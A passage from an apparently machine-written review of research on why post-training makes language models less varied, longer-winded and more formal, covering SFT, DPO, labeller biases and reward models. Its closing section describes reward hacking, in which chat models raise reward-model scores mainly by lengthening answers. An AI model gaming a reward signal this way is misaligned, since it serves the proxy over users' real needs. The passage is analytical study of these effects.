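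The result also depends on the length of the answers, which Liu normally cut off after 40 tokens. Of 50 questions put to Qwen3-14B, 32% had answers that all fell into a single group at that limit, but only 8% did when the limit was 200 tokens. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because longer answers give a model more chances to vary its wording.

Liu's check on the cut-off also contains an error. The reported share of questions with one group rises from 28% to 55% as the required similarity goes from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can only split groups, so the share should fall. Either the paper misdescribes the rule or some of the figures are wrong.

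Differences in training probably also account for some of the disagreement. Zephyr and Tulu 3 gave different results on the same measure, even though both used a β of 0.1 for DPO. Zephyr's preference pairs came from one dataset, while Tulu 3 used a mixture from several fields. Tulu 3 also corrected for length and added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DPO. Liu tested Tulu 3's last two stages together, so it isn't clear which of them restored the variety.

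#### A comparison with equal lengths

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) avoid some of these problems in *I've Seen How This Goes*, a study of an older Olmo model. They cut the answers to each prompt to the same length and used a separate base model to measure how similar the answers were. They gave this base model ten answers in a row. If the earlier answers made the last one easy to predict, the answers had a lot in common in wording, structure or ideas. Random characters are also hard to predict, so the score gives less credit to incoherent text.

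On 150 everyday prompts, Olmo 2 scored 0.481 as a base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop and DPO for most of the rest. On 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, SFT's share was about 63%. (For the everyday prompts, the paper gives the drop at DPO a p-value of 1.0, which would mean no evidence of a drop at all. The text calls the drop significant and the reported effect is large, so this is probably a misprint.)

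These answers were also sampled at Liu's temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, which favours the likeliest tokens and can make a narrow model look even narrower. SFT caused the largest drop at both settings, so temperature is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

The comparison is still biased because Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model the prompt alone, but gave the later models the prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Base models often continue a bare question instead of answering it, so some of the variety that SFT removed probably came from outputs that didn't answer the question.

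### When the formal style appears

The choice of prompt for the base model affects measurements of style even more than measurements of variety. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how far models match a user's informal way of writing. The base version of Olmo 2 7B reproduced 0.413 of a user's informality when given the chat template that later versions use, but only 0.023 when given the same conversation as a plain transcript. The figure after SFT was 0.039. So SFT either removed nearly all of the model's informality or slightly increased it, depending on which base-model prompt is used for comparison.

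The researchers tried three ways of prompting the base model in six families of models, and counted a decline at SFT only if it appeared with all three. Informality declined by this standard in three families. The effect of preference training is easier to judge, because the SFT and DPO models use the same template. Preference training reduced the matching of informal style in all ten families tested. In Olmo 2 7B, the matching score fell from 0.039 to 0.009. This is the best evidence that preference training adds to formality, although it measures how well a model adapts to a casual user, which isn't quite the same as how formal its ordinary answers are.

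Another way to prompt a base model is to show it three sample exchanges first, but the model may copy their layout as well as how they answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore uses two versions of the samples, one with lists and bold type and one without, to see how much of the difference comes from the formatting.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) looked for the style that makes text recognisable as machine-written. The researchers tried to remove this style from checkpoints of Olmo and Tulu and checked the results with Pangram, an AI-writing detector. For Tulu's SFT model, removing the style cut the detection rate by 51 percentage points for college essays and 59 for scientific abstracts. SFT generally left the strongest and most consistent signature, while DPO and reinforcement learning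 contributed more in particular genres, such as news. This doesn't contradict the finding about informality, because a detectable style need not be formal.

#### The claim that alignment training has no effect

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that RLHF does not make AI style worse. Mahapatra compared four base models with chat models by having each write essays on 15 topics and counting 24 features, including bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion". The table shows how often the features appeared relative to human text, averaged across all 24.

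| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The average rose in three of the four pairs, and the mean change was +373%. None of the differences was statistically significant, probably because the test was too weak to detect an effect, though Mahapatra concludes that alignment training has none. Markdown headers alone account for more than four-fifths of the OLMo chat model's average, and even a large effect can fail a significance test when the numbers are that erratic.

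The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF because it included no SFT-only checkpoints, so any difference could come from any part of post-training. The two Mistral models aren't a matched pair, since the base model is version 0.3 and the chat model is version 0.2.

Even without post-training, the base models used these features several times as often as the human writers did. However, all 15 prompts asked for expository essays, while the human texts were a mixture of documents. People also write "in conclusion" more often in essays than elsewhere, so some of the formality that readers notice in chatbots may come from the kind of text users ask for.

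### Can example answers make a model uniform?

If SFT causes most of the loss, models trained only on examples should also become less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this by asking models to make random choices with given probabilities. The researchers measured the error by total variation distance, which is 0 when the choices match the requested probabilities and 1 when the two don't overlap. The chat version of Mistral 7B, which its developers describe as trained by SFT without RLHF, had an average error 0.26 higher than its base model's. The gap was 0.15 for Llama 3.1, which went through RLHF, and 0.34 for Qwen2.5, whose training included DPO.

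So a model can get worse at varying its choices without any RLHF. Not all further training has this effect. In one comparison, further training on text without instructions slightly reduced a base model's sampling error, from 0.203 to 0.168, while instruction tuning the same model raised it to 0.540. The base models weren't good at the task either, and choosing at random is very different from writing a story. But the result is consistent with the Olmo findings and with the experiment by Springer and colleagues, in which fitting a model more closely to example answers reduced variety.

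#### The SFT loss

SFT could narrow a model because of its loss or because of its examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that the loss has no built-in tendency towards uniformity. They measure uniformity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If answer a has probability π(a), that chance is

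C = Σ π(a)²

If people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, C is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a C of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing the model's C by the people's gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio of 1 would mean the two values match, a higher ratio means the model is too uniform, and a lower one means it is too varied.

The SFT loss penalises this model because it averages over the people's answers. Half of them chose the answer to which the model gives only a 10% chance, and each of those adds a large amount to the loss. Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the model's variety can be:

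|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The KL term here is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest loss any model could achieve. As it approaches zero, the model's variety must approach that of the people. In the example, the gap is 0.32 and the limit is about 0.71, so the guarantee is loose until the loss is close to its minimum. With too few examples, the model can be too uniform or too varied.

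They then trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, but with enough examples, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models started on both sides of the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and moved towards it. Ordinary SFT therefore corrected mode collapse in models that had already been through post-training.

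The surveys contained many people's answers to the same question, whereas a typical set of chat examples has only one answer to each prompt. Such data can teach a model that this answer is good, but not that other people would have answered differently. Repeating the same examples, as OpenAI did sixteen times for InstructGPT, can then push the model further towards that answer. A model trained with this loss will therefore learn variety if the examples contain it, but ordinary chat examples may contain very little. Skobelev and colleagues did not test open-ended conversation, where matching a population's full range of answers would take far more data than for a survey with a few options.

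#### Chat templates

The template may also contribute. During SFT, the same markers surround every example, so the model can learn to treat them as a signal to write in its assistant style. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to prompts with the full template, with meaningless markers in the same layout, and with plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". For news writing, the researchers measured how much the answers varied in length, number of sentences and share of content words. They conclude that the template itself reduces variety.

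This would mean that some of a model's range survives training and that the usual prompt format hides it. It also makes the stage comparisons harder to interpret, because they often introduce the template at the same point as SFT. However, the template isn't really a rival explanation to SFT, because a model learns what the template's markers mean only through training.

### Elias and the lighthouse

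Hamilton and Mimno (2026) provide evidence about training data in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They asked four models (Olmo's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) for 20,000 stories, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, "lighthouse", and seven occupations, such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

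These words are rare in human fiction. Elias appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, but about 2,430 times per million in the models' stories. The Olmo 3 pretraining data doesn't explain the difference, since Elias appears only about four times per million words in its fiction. The rate rises to 53 in the fiction used for post-training, still far below the rate in the models' stories.

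Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. Only 3.8% of them contained any of the 11 words, and the share was higher in the later stages.

| Stage | Stories | Stories with one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The rising share of lighthouse stories is consistent with preference training having taught the models to write about lighthouses, but does not establish it. SFT still contained more than twice as many of these stories as the later stages combined. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. DPO learns from the difference between the two stories, so if lighthouses were just as common in the rejected ones, training on the pairs would not particularly favour them.

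Differences in the requests may also help explain the gap between 88.3% and 3.8%. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about video games, cartoons and Japanese media. A model asked for a story about a particular cartoon character has little room to add a lighthouse keeper called Elias, but "Write a story" leaves the choice entirely to the model. A fairer comparison would use only the training stories that answered similarly open requests. The share might be much higher among those stories, but nobody has checked.

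Another possible explanation, which Hamilton and Mimno call speculation, is that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training fiction. A lonely lighthouse keeper is an inoffensive alternative. This would explain why rival companies' models settled on similar stories, but so would training on one another's answers. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data for each training stage but generated stories only with finished models. Olmo's intermediate checkpoints are public, so researchers could generate a thousand stories with each and see when Elias first appears.

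### Why the stage doesn't identify the cause

Even that experiment would show only when the changes appear, not what causes them. When Think moves from SFT to DPO, its developers replace 2.3 million example answers with about 200,000 preference pairs and also change the loss. If the answers become more alike, the cause could be the pairs, the new loss, or both.

The size of a drop also depends on the earlier training. DPO removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think. If Think's training examples had been more varied, DPO might have removed much more, and preference training would have looked like the main cause in the same study.

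A drop in variety at the DPO or RLHF stage cannot settle the dispute over whether the labels or the objective is responsible. If labellers have a typicality bias, preferring the more familiar of two equally good texts, variety will fall at that stage. It will also fall if the objective concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers, even when the labels are unbiased.

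## Do the people and models who label answers favour long, formal and familiar text?

Labellers tend to choose the longer of two answers and slightly favour the more formal one. AI judges usually show the same tendencies, sometimes more strongly. The case that labellers prefer familiar text is weaker, because predictable text also tends to be coherent, which is a good reason to prefer it. There is little evidence that chatbots use words such as "delve" because of labellers' regional English.

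### How a preference becomes a label

Companies publish little about their labellers. Most are young people in the Global South, and many are underpaid and stressed, according to *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that one human judgement takes about three minutes and costs $0.75. They paid about $0.05 for a GPT-4 judgement, which helps explain why AI judges now do so much of the labelling.

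Labellers' instructions can be detailed, as OpenAI's were for InstructGPT, or very loose. When Juzek and Ward imitated the labelling process, they asked people which text they "overall prefer" and told them to do their best with hard choices. Instructions can probably change which answers people favour. OpenAI told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, but visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers, get no such advice and slightly disfavour answers that admit uncertainty.

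Some labellers don't read the answers. Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online at about $15 an hour, and hid an instruction in two of the texts to click the left-hand button. They excluded 158 people who failed this check. Removing others who answered too fast or finished too few items brought the total excluded to 47% of participants. Companies may screen their labellers more strictly, but a labeller in a hurry has a reason to judge by whatever is quickest to see, such as length, layout or an impressive word.

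A forced choice also records only which answer won, not why. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's eyes as they compared answers. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other said that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in patties. The labeller chose the mayonnaise answer after looking mostly at its odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. The labeller may have found the remark funny, or may just have been confused by it.

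*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that even careful labellers may give different weight to accuracy, concision, empathy and tone, and that choosing between two answers tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking ones. Some datasets let labellers declare a tie or say how strongly they prefer an answer, but many record only a winner. Asking more people doesn't always help, because three people choosing at random between two answers will always produce a majority. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is near chance, the majority label mostly reflects who happened to be asked.

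### Length

In an early study, Saito and colleagues compared people's and AI judges' preference for longer answers. They had a small chat model, Vicuna, write 100 answers to each of three prompts, including a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, judging each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory results as draws. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

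The longer posts may have been better, so Saito and colleagues turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen between two conversations. People leaned towards longer answers there too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had picked the longer answer, but much less often when they had picked the shorter one. So GPT-4 had a stronger preference for length than people did. On a scale where zero means length makes no difference to agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

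More recent measurements cover many more labellers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had labelled each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in each pair was more verbose, more formal and so on. Each trait's score is roughly the share of pairs in which the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost. If every pair differed in verbosity, a score of 0.30 would mean that the more verbose answer won 65% of the time.

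| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured layout | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

Verbosity scored higher than the other traits in the table for every kind of labeller. Its score was lower for experts than for non-experts, and GPT-4 Turbo's score was almost the same as the non-experts'. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes, verbosity scored only 0.16, about the same as structured layout (0.17) and above factual correctness (0.11). One answer is longer in nearly every pair, but both answers may be correct in many pairs, so these scores don't show that voters care more about length than truth.

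The preference for long answers is stronger in some sets of labels than in others. In the human labels that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the winning answers averaged 956 characters and the losing ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. A slight skew can still matter, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies it, though this happens in the reward model and the training rather than in the labels.

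#### Newer AI judges

AI judges still favour length in at least some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. In simulated conversations with six turns, the difference was 3.00 places. However, a longer medical answer may well contain more useful advice, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of length.

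Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training gives models this preference. They had each checkpoint of OLMo 2 and Zephyr, both with about 7 billion parameters, compare 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. When they asked which story was "more creative", the preference for longer stories grew from the base model to the final version in both families. When they asked which was "better", it grew in Zephyr, but OLMo 2 preferred shorter stories to begin with and preferred them more strongly after training. The researchers had cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended in mid-sentence, which may explain OLMo 2's preference. Even so, the results show that post-training doesn't always make a model favour longer text.

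The best way to test whether labellers prefer length itself is to add words without adding content. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers padded lists by repeating their items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded lists more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. So word count alone can't explain GPT-4's preference for long blog posts. It may prefer the extra detail, as some human labellers probably do, but that doesn't show whether users want it.

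### Formality

The evidence on formality is weaker. All five sets of MultiPref labels favour the more formal answer, but the scores are only about a third to under half of those for verbosity. GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the human labels, so replacing human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's would probably make a model's language more formal. Findeis and colleagues also found a preference for polite and less casual language in PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations that concentrates on controversial subjects. Those subjects may explain some of the preference, since people may well want a more careful tone when they discuss abortion than when they ask for a joke.

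These findings are correlations, as Findeis and colleagues stress. A formal answer may have won because it was also longer, better organised or more accurate. Labellers in these studies never chose between an answer and a casual rewrite of it with the same content and length.

One comparison suggests that people who prefer long answers do not necessarily prefer formal ones. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tested on Chatbot Arena was far more verbose than the public release. It was also more enthusiastic, used more personal pronouns and was less formal, scoring −0.37 for formal language. If this version was tuned to win votes, its developers apparently did not think voters wanted formal answers.

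### Did labellers' English give chatbots "delve"?

In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT overused "delve" because the workers who trained it came from countries such as Nigeria, where the word is common in business English. Hern wrote that the result was a system that "writes slightly like an African". The idea spread widely, and some personal testimony supports it. After the investor Paul Graham tweeted that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed.

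Those replies show that real people use the word, but not that Nigerians use it more than other English speakers do, or that labellers taught it to ChatGPT. Hern's explanation could also work in two ways. Workers who write example answers would affect SFT, while those who choose between answers would affect the preference labels.

Corpus evidence gives the Nigerian version little support. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news for "delve into". The phrase was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. But news isn't business English. The collection also runs from 2010 to the present, and use of the phrase roughly tripled in 2023, so the national figures may partly reflect where journalists use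 chatbots. Companies can also hire labellers in India or Malaysia, so the search is stronger evidence against Nigeria as the source than against regional English in general.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had already checked the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries. They found no variety of English in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. This is a weak test for "delve", because most of the collections contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in medical abstracts from 2020, and at that rate a collection might easily contain it once or never.

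#### Asking people to choose

Juzek and Ward also tested the other half of the explanation, that labellers prefer texts containing such words. In their first experiment, they showed 201 people in India pairs of scientific abstracts, one with several words ChatGPT uses unusually often and one without. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily have been chance. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. Juzek and Ward considered the experiment inconclusive. They had made ChatGPT include the words, which probably made some of the abstracts worse.

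Their second experiment avoided this problem. They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue thousands of medical abstracts, and recorded which words the chat version used more often. It used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. The chat version then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 new abstracts. For 30 of these abstracts, the researchers paired a version containing many of the favoured words with one of about the same length containing few. The 400 participants came from the Global South, 90% of them from Africa.

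After the exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the version with more of the favoured words. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every choice as independent, although each person made many choices and each pair appeared more than a hundred times. They also fitted a model that allows for this and gives the same 52.4%, but they tested whether that figure differs from zero, not from the 50% expected from guessing. Based on the standard error implied by their result, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.13). The experiment therefore suggests a small preference but doesn't establish one.

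It also doesn't cover "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing that word or any of 20 other notorious ones. When the wordier version of a pair used "nuanced", only 46.6% chose it, contrary to the overall result. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest the word may have stood out.

Neither experiment had a comparison group, which is the most important limitation for the regional explanation. If people in London or Chicago also prefer these words 52% of the time, geography does not explain the preference. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is age, region, dialect or the task itself, in which a hurried reader may take a sophisticated word as a sign of quality. The words could also come from the example answers used in SFT, which the chat version of Llama had been through as well as preference training.

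### Familiarity

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the NoveltyBench team) makes the fullest argument that labellers cause uniformity. It starts from psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Labellers should therefore have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

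To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to an answer, since base models learn from a huge amount of ordinary text. They then write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

r_true is the true quality of answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the answer's probability under the base model, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. The strength of the bias, α, is positive if labellers give familiar answers a bonus and zero if they care only about quality.

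#### Estimating the bias

Zhang and colleagues estimated α with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer to which the base model gave a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. At these values, when an answer goes from one standard deviation less familiar than the other to one standard deviation more familiar, its chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, their estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

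Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and used five base models to check which answer in each pair was more likely. The winning answer was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of cases. They describe this as evidence about human labellers, but GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets and another mixes human and AI labels. They also didn't match the answers for correctness in this check.

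#### From a small bias to uniform answers

The next step uses the exact solution for RLHF, in which the best chat model multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(r/β). Putting the biased reward into that formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref(y|x))

The noise term has gone because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The last factor is just π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

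π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For answers of equal quality, the middle factor is the same and drops out. Training then only raises the reference model's probabilities to the power γ. Whenever α is positive, γ is above 1, so training shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to produce "river" as "thief" as a metaphor for time, and both are equally good. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 1 + 0.57/0.1 = 6.7, and the odds in favour of "river" rise from 2 to 1 to 2^6.7, or about 104 to 1. The probability of "thief" falls from a third to about 1%. With a heavier penalty, β = 0.5, γ is 2.14 and the odds are only about 4.4 to 1.

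This example is only illustrative, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, α is divided by 100, so the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 100), or about 1.06, and odds of 2 to 1 rise only to about 2.08 to 1. The estimated bias could make a model choose the same name or number nearly every time, but it would barely change how often the model chose one whole paragraph over another.

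The derivation also treats the base model as both the measure of familiarity and the starting point for preference training, but that training normally starts from the SFT model. If SFT has already made "thief" rare, a bias towards familiar text will make it rarer, but the bias didn't cause the initial drop.

#### Is the familiar answer just better?

One of two equally correct answers may be clearer, more complete or better organised, and a base model will often assign the better-written one a higher probability. Some of the estimated α could therefore come from labellers sensibly preferring the better answer.

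Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but found it hard to separate predictability from quality. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made Zephyr's stories less predictable but also made some incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, but later the river has been gone for centuries and its absence from the map is a mystery. They also picked out ordinary stories that were unusually hard to predict, and some of those didn't make sense either.

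Across both methods, the two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable, and they preferred the more predictable one in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers had chosen four of them as extreme cases. But a labeller who made the same choices would appear to have a typicality bias, when they may only have been avoiding incoherent stories.

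In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes AI judges prefer predictable writing. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed their choices as judges. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The experiment used small models and short stories, so larger judges might behave differently. It also can't show whether people have the bias.

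#### Why familiarity doesn't explain length

Typicality bias can't explain long answers by itself. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the total log-probability falls as the answer grows. In the short stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, it typically falls by about 2 per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −200 and a 200-token answer −400. With α = 0.57, the longer answer would get 114 points less reward and labellers would essentially never choose it, but in reality they choose the longer answer more often than not.

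Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but still gives no clear reason to prefer length. Longer answers can also have a better average, because the first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict. Zhang and colleagues didn't adjust for length when they estimated α, so part of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for long text.

### Why the prompting remedy doesn't identify the cause

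Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, as measured with embeddings. They asked one model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, all three stories they print begin with a woman named Elara vanishing from her bed. With the new prompt, one story is about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and a third is about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

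Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. When human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, the ordinary prompt got 1.83, a request for a list of jokes got 2.93, and the version with probabilities got 3.01. For stories, though, a plain list barely helped. A model that can see its earlier answers can avoid repeating them, which is also why the models in NoveltyBench gave more varied answers when asked for a different one.

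The remedy's success shows that the model can still give a range of answers it doesn't normally use, but not why it stopped using them. Zhang and colleagues' proof that the remedy can work starts by assuming that the model always gives the same answer to an ordinary prompt, and the rest of the proof doesn't use α. Asking for a list with probabilities could therefore help just as much if narrow examples or the training objective had caused the collapse.

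*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows the same gap in a simpler task. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model chose and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

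Preference labels can't be the only reason for such failures, because Mistral's chat version also became worse at choosing, even though it was trained without RLHF. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So the error grew about as much during SFT as during preference training, and it rose slightly further in the last stage, where programs check the answers.

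Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model also suggest more than one cause. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Typicality bias in the preference labels could explain the ten-point drop during DPO, but not directly the 25-point drop during SFT. It could have contributed to the SFT drop only if the example answers came from models that had already learned labellers' tastes, or were selected using labellers' ratings.

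## Does the reward model exaggerate what the labels say?

Reward models can turn a mild preference among labellers into a near-fixed rule, most clearly for length. In 2023, reward models trained on labels that only slightly favoured longer answers gave scores that mostly tracked length. Some recent reward models, however, penalise long answers. The evidence on other features is mixed. Reward models favour jargon more often than people do, but they favour lists just as often as people do.

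### How a slight tilt becomes a rule

Suppose labellers choose the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, and a reward model learns nothing about their other reasons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it should score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. That gap correctly reflects the odds, but it ranks the longer answer first in every pair, including the 44.3% in which labellers chose the shorter one.

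RLHF then trains the chat model to favor the longer answer. With a β of 0.04, the exact solution multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300. Real training stops well short of this but moves in the same direction. A better reward model would limit the damage, because differences in accuracy or clarity would often outweigh a bonus of 0.23. If the reward model has learned only about length, the chat model can raise its score only by writing longer answers.

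This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that is easy to detect and often goes with the right answer. Length is much easier to detect than accuracy, which takes knowledge to judge.

The reward model can also apply the rule to answers outside the range that labellers saw. If they only saw answers of 100 to 200 words, it may still add points for length at 500. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes work on over-optimization by Leo Gao and others, who found that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grew predictably as training optimized more strongly for the score.

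### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiments on length, which used three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. RLCD had no human labels. A model wrote both answers, one under a prompt designed to make it worse, and the other counted as the preferred one. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with PPO.

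| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model ranked correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question.

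One WebGPT question asked why adults don't roll off the bed. Before RLHF, the model answered in one sentence that adults have the muscle memory to keep still. After RLHF, it wrote seven sentences, mentioning safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The longer answer was sometimes better. When asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the earlier model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The later one correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other options were wrong.

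To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared reward scores within each group before and after RLHF. Higher scores within a group would mean the answers had improved in ways other than length. On WebGPT, such improvements accounted for only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.82, and nearly all the rest came from longer answers.

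The 2% figure is uncertain because the WebGPT answers before and after RLHF overlapped little in length, which left few answers of similar length to compare. A version trained with three times the KL penalty stayed closer to the original length. Its gain was smaller, and 15% of that gain was unrelated to length. The equivalent figure for RLCD was 19%. Length still accounts for most of the gain in both, but not in Stack, perhaps because Stack's answers were already close to the length limit.

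#### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

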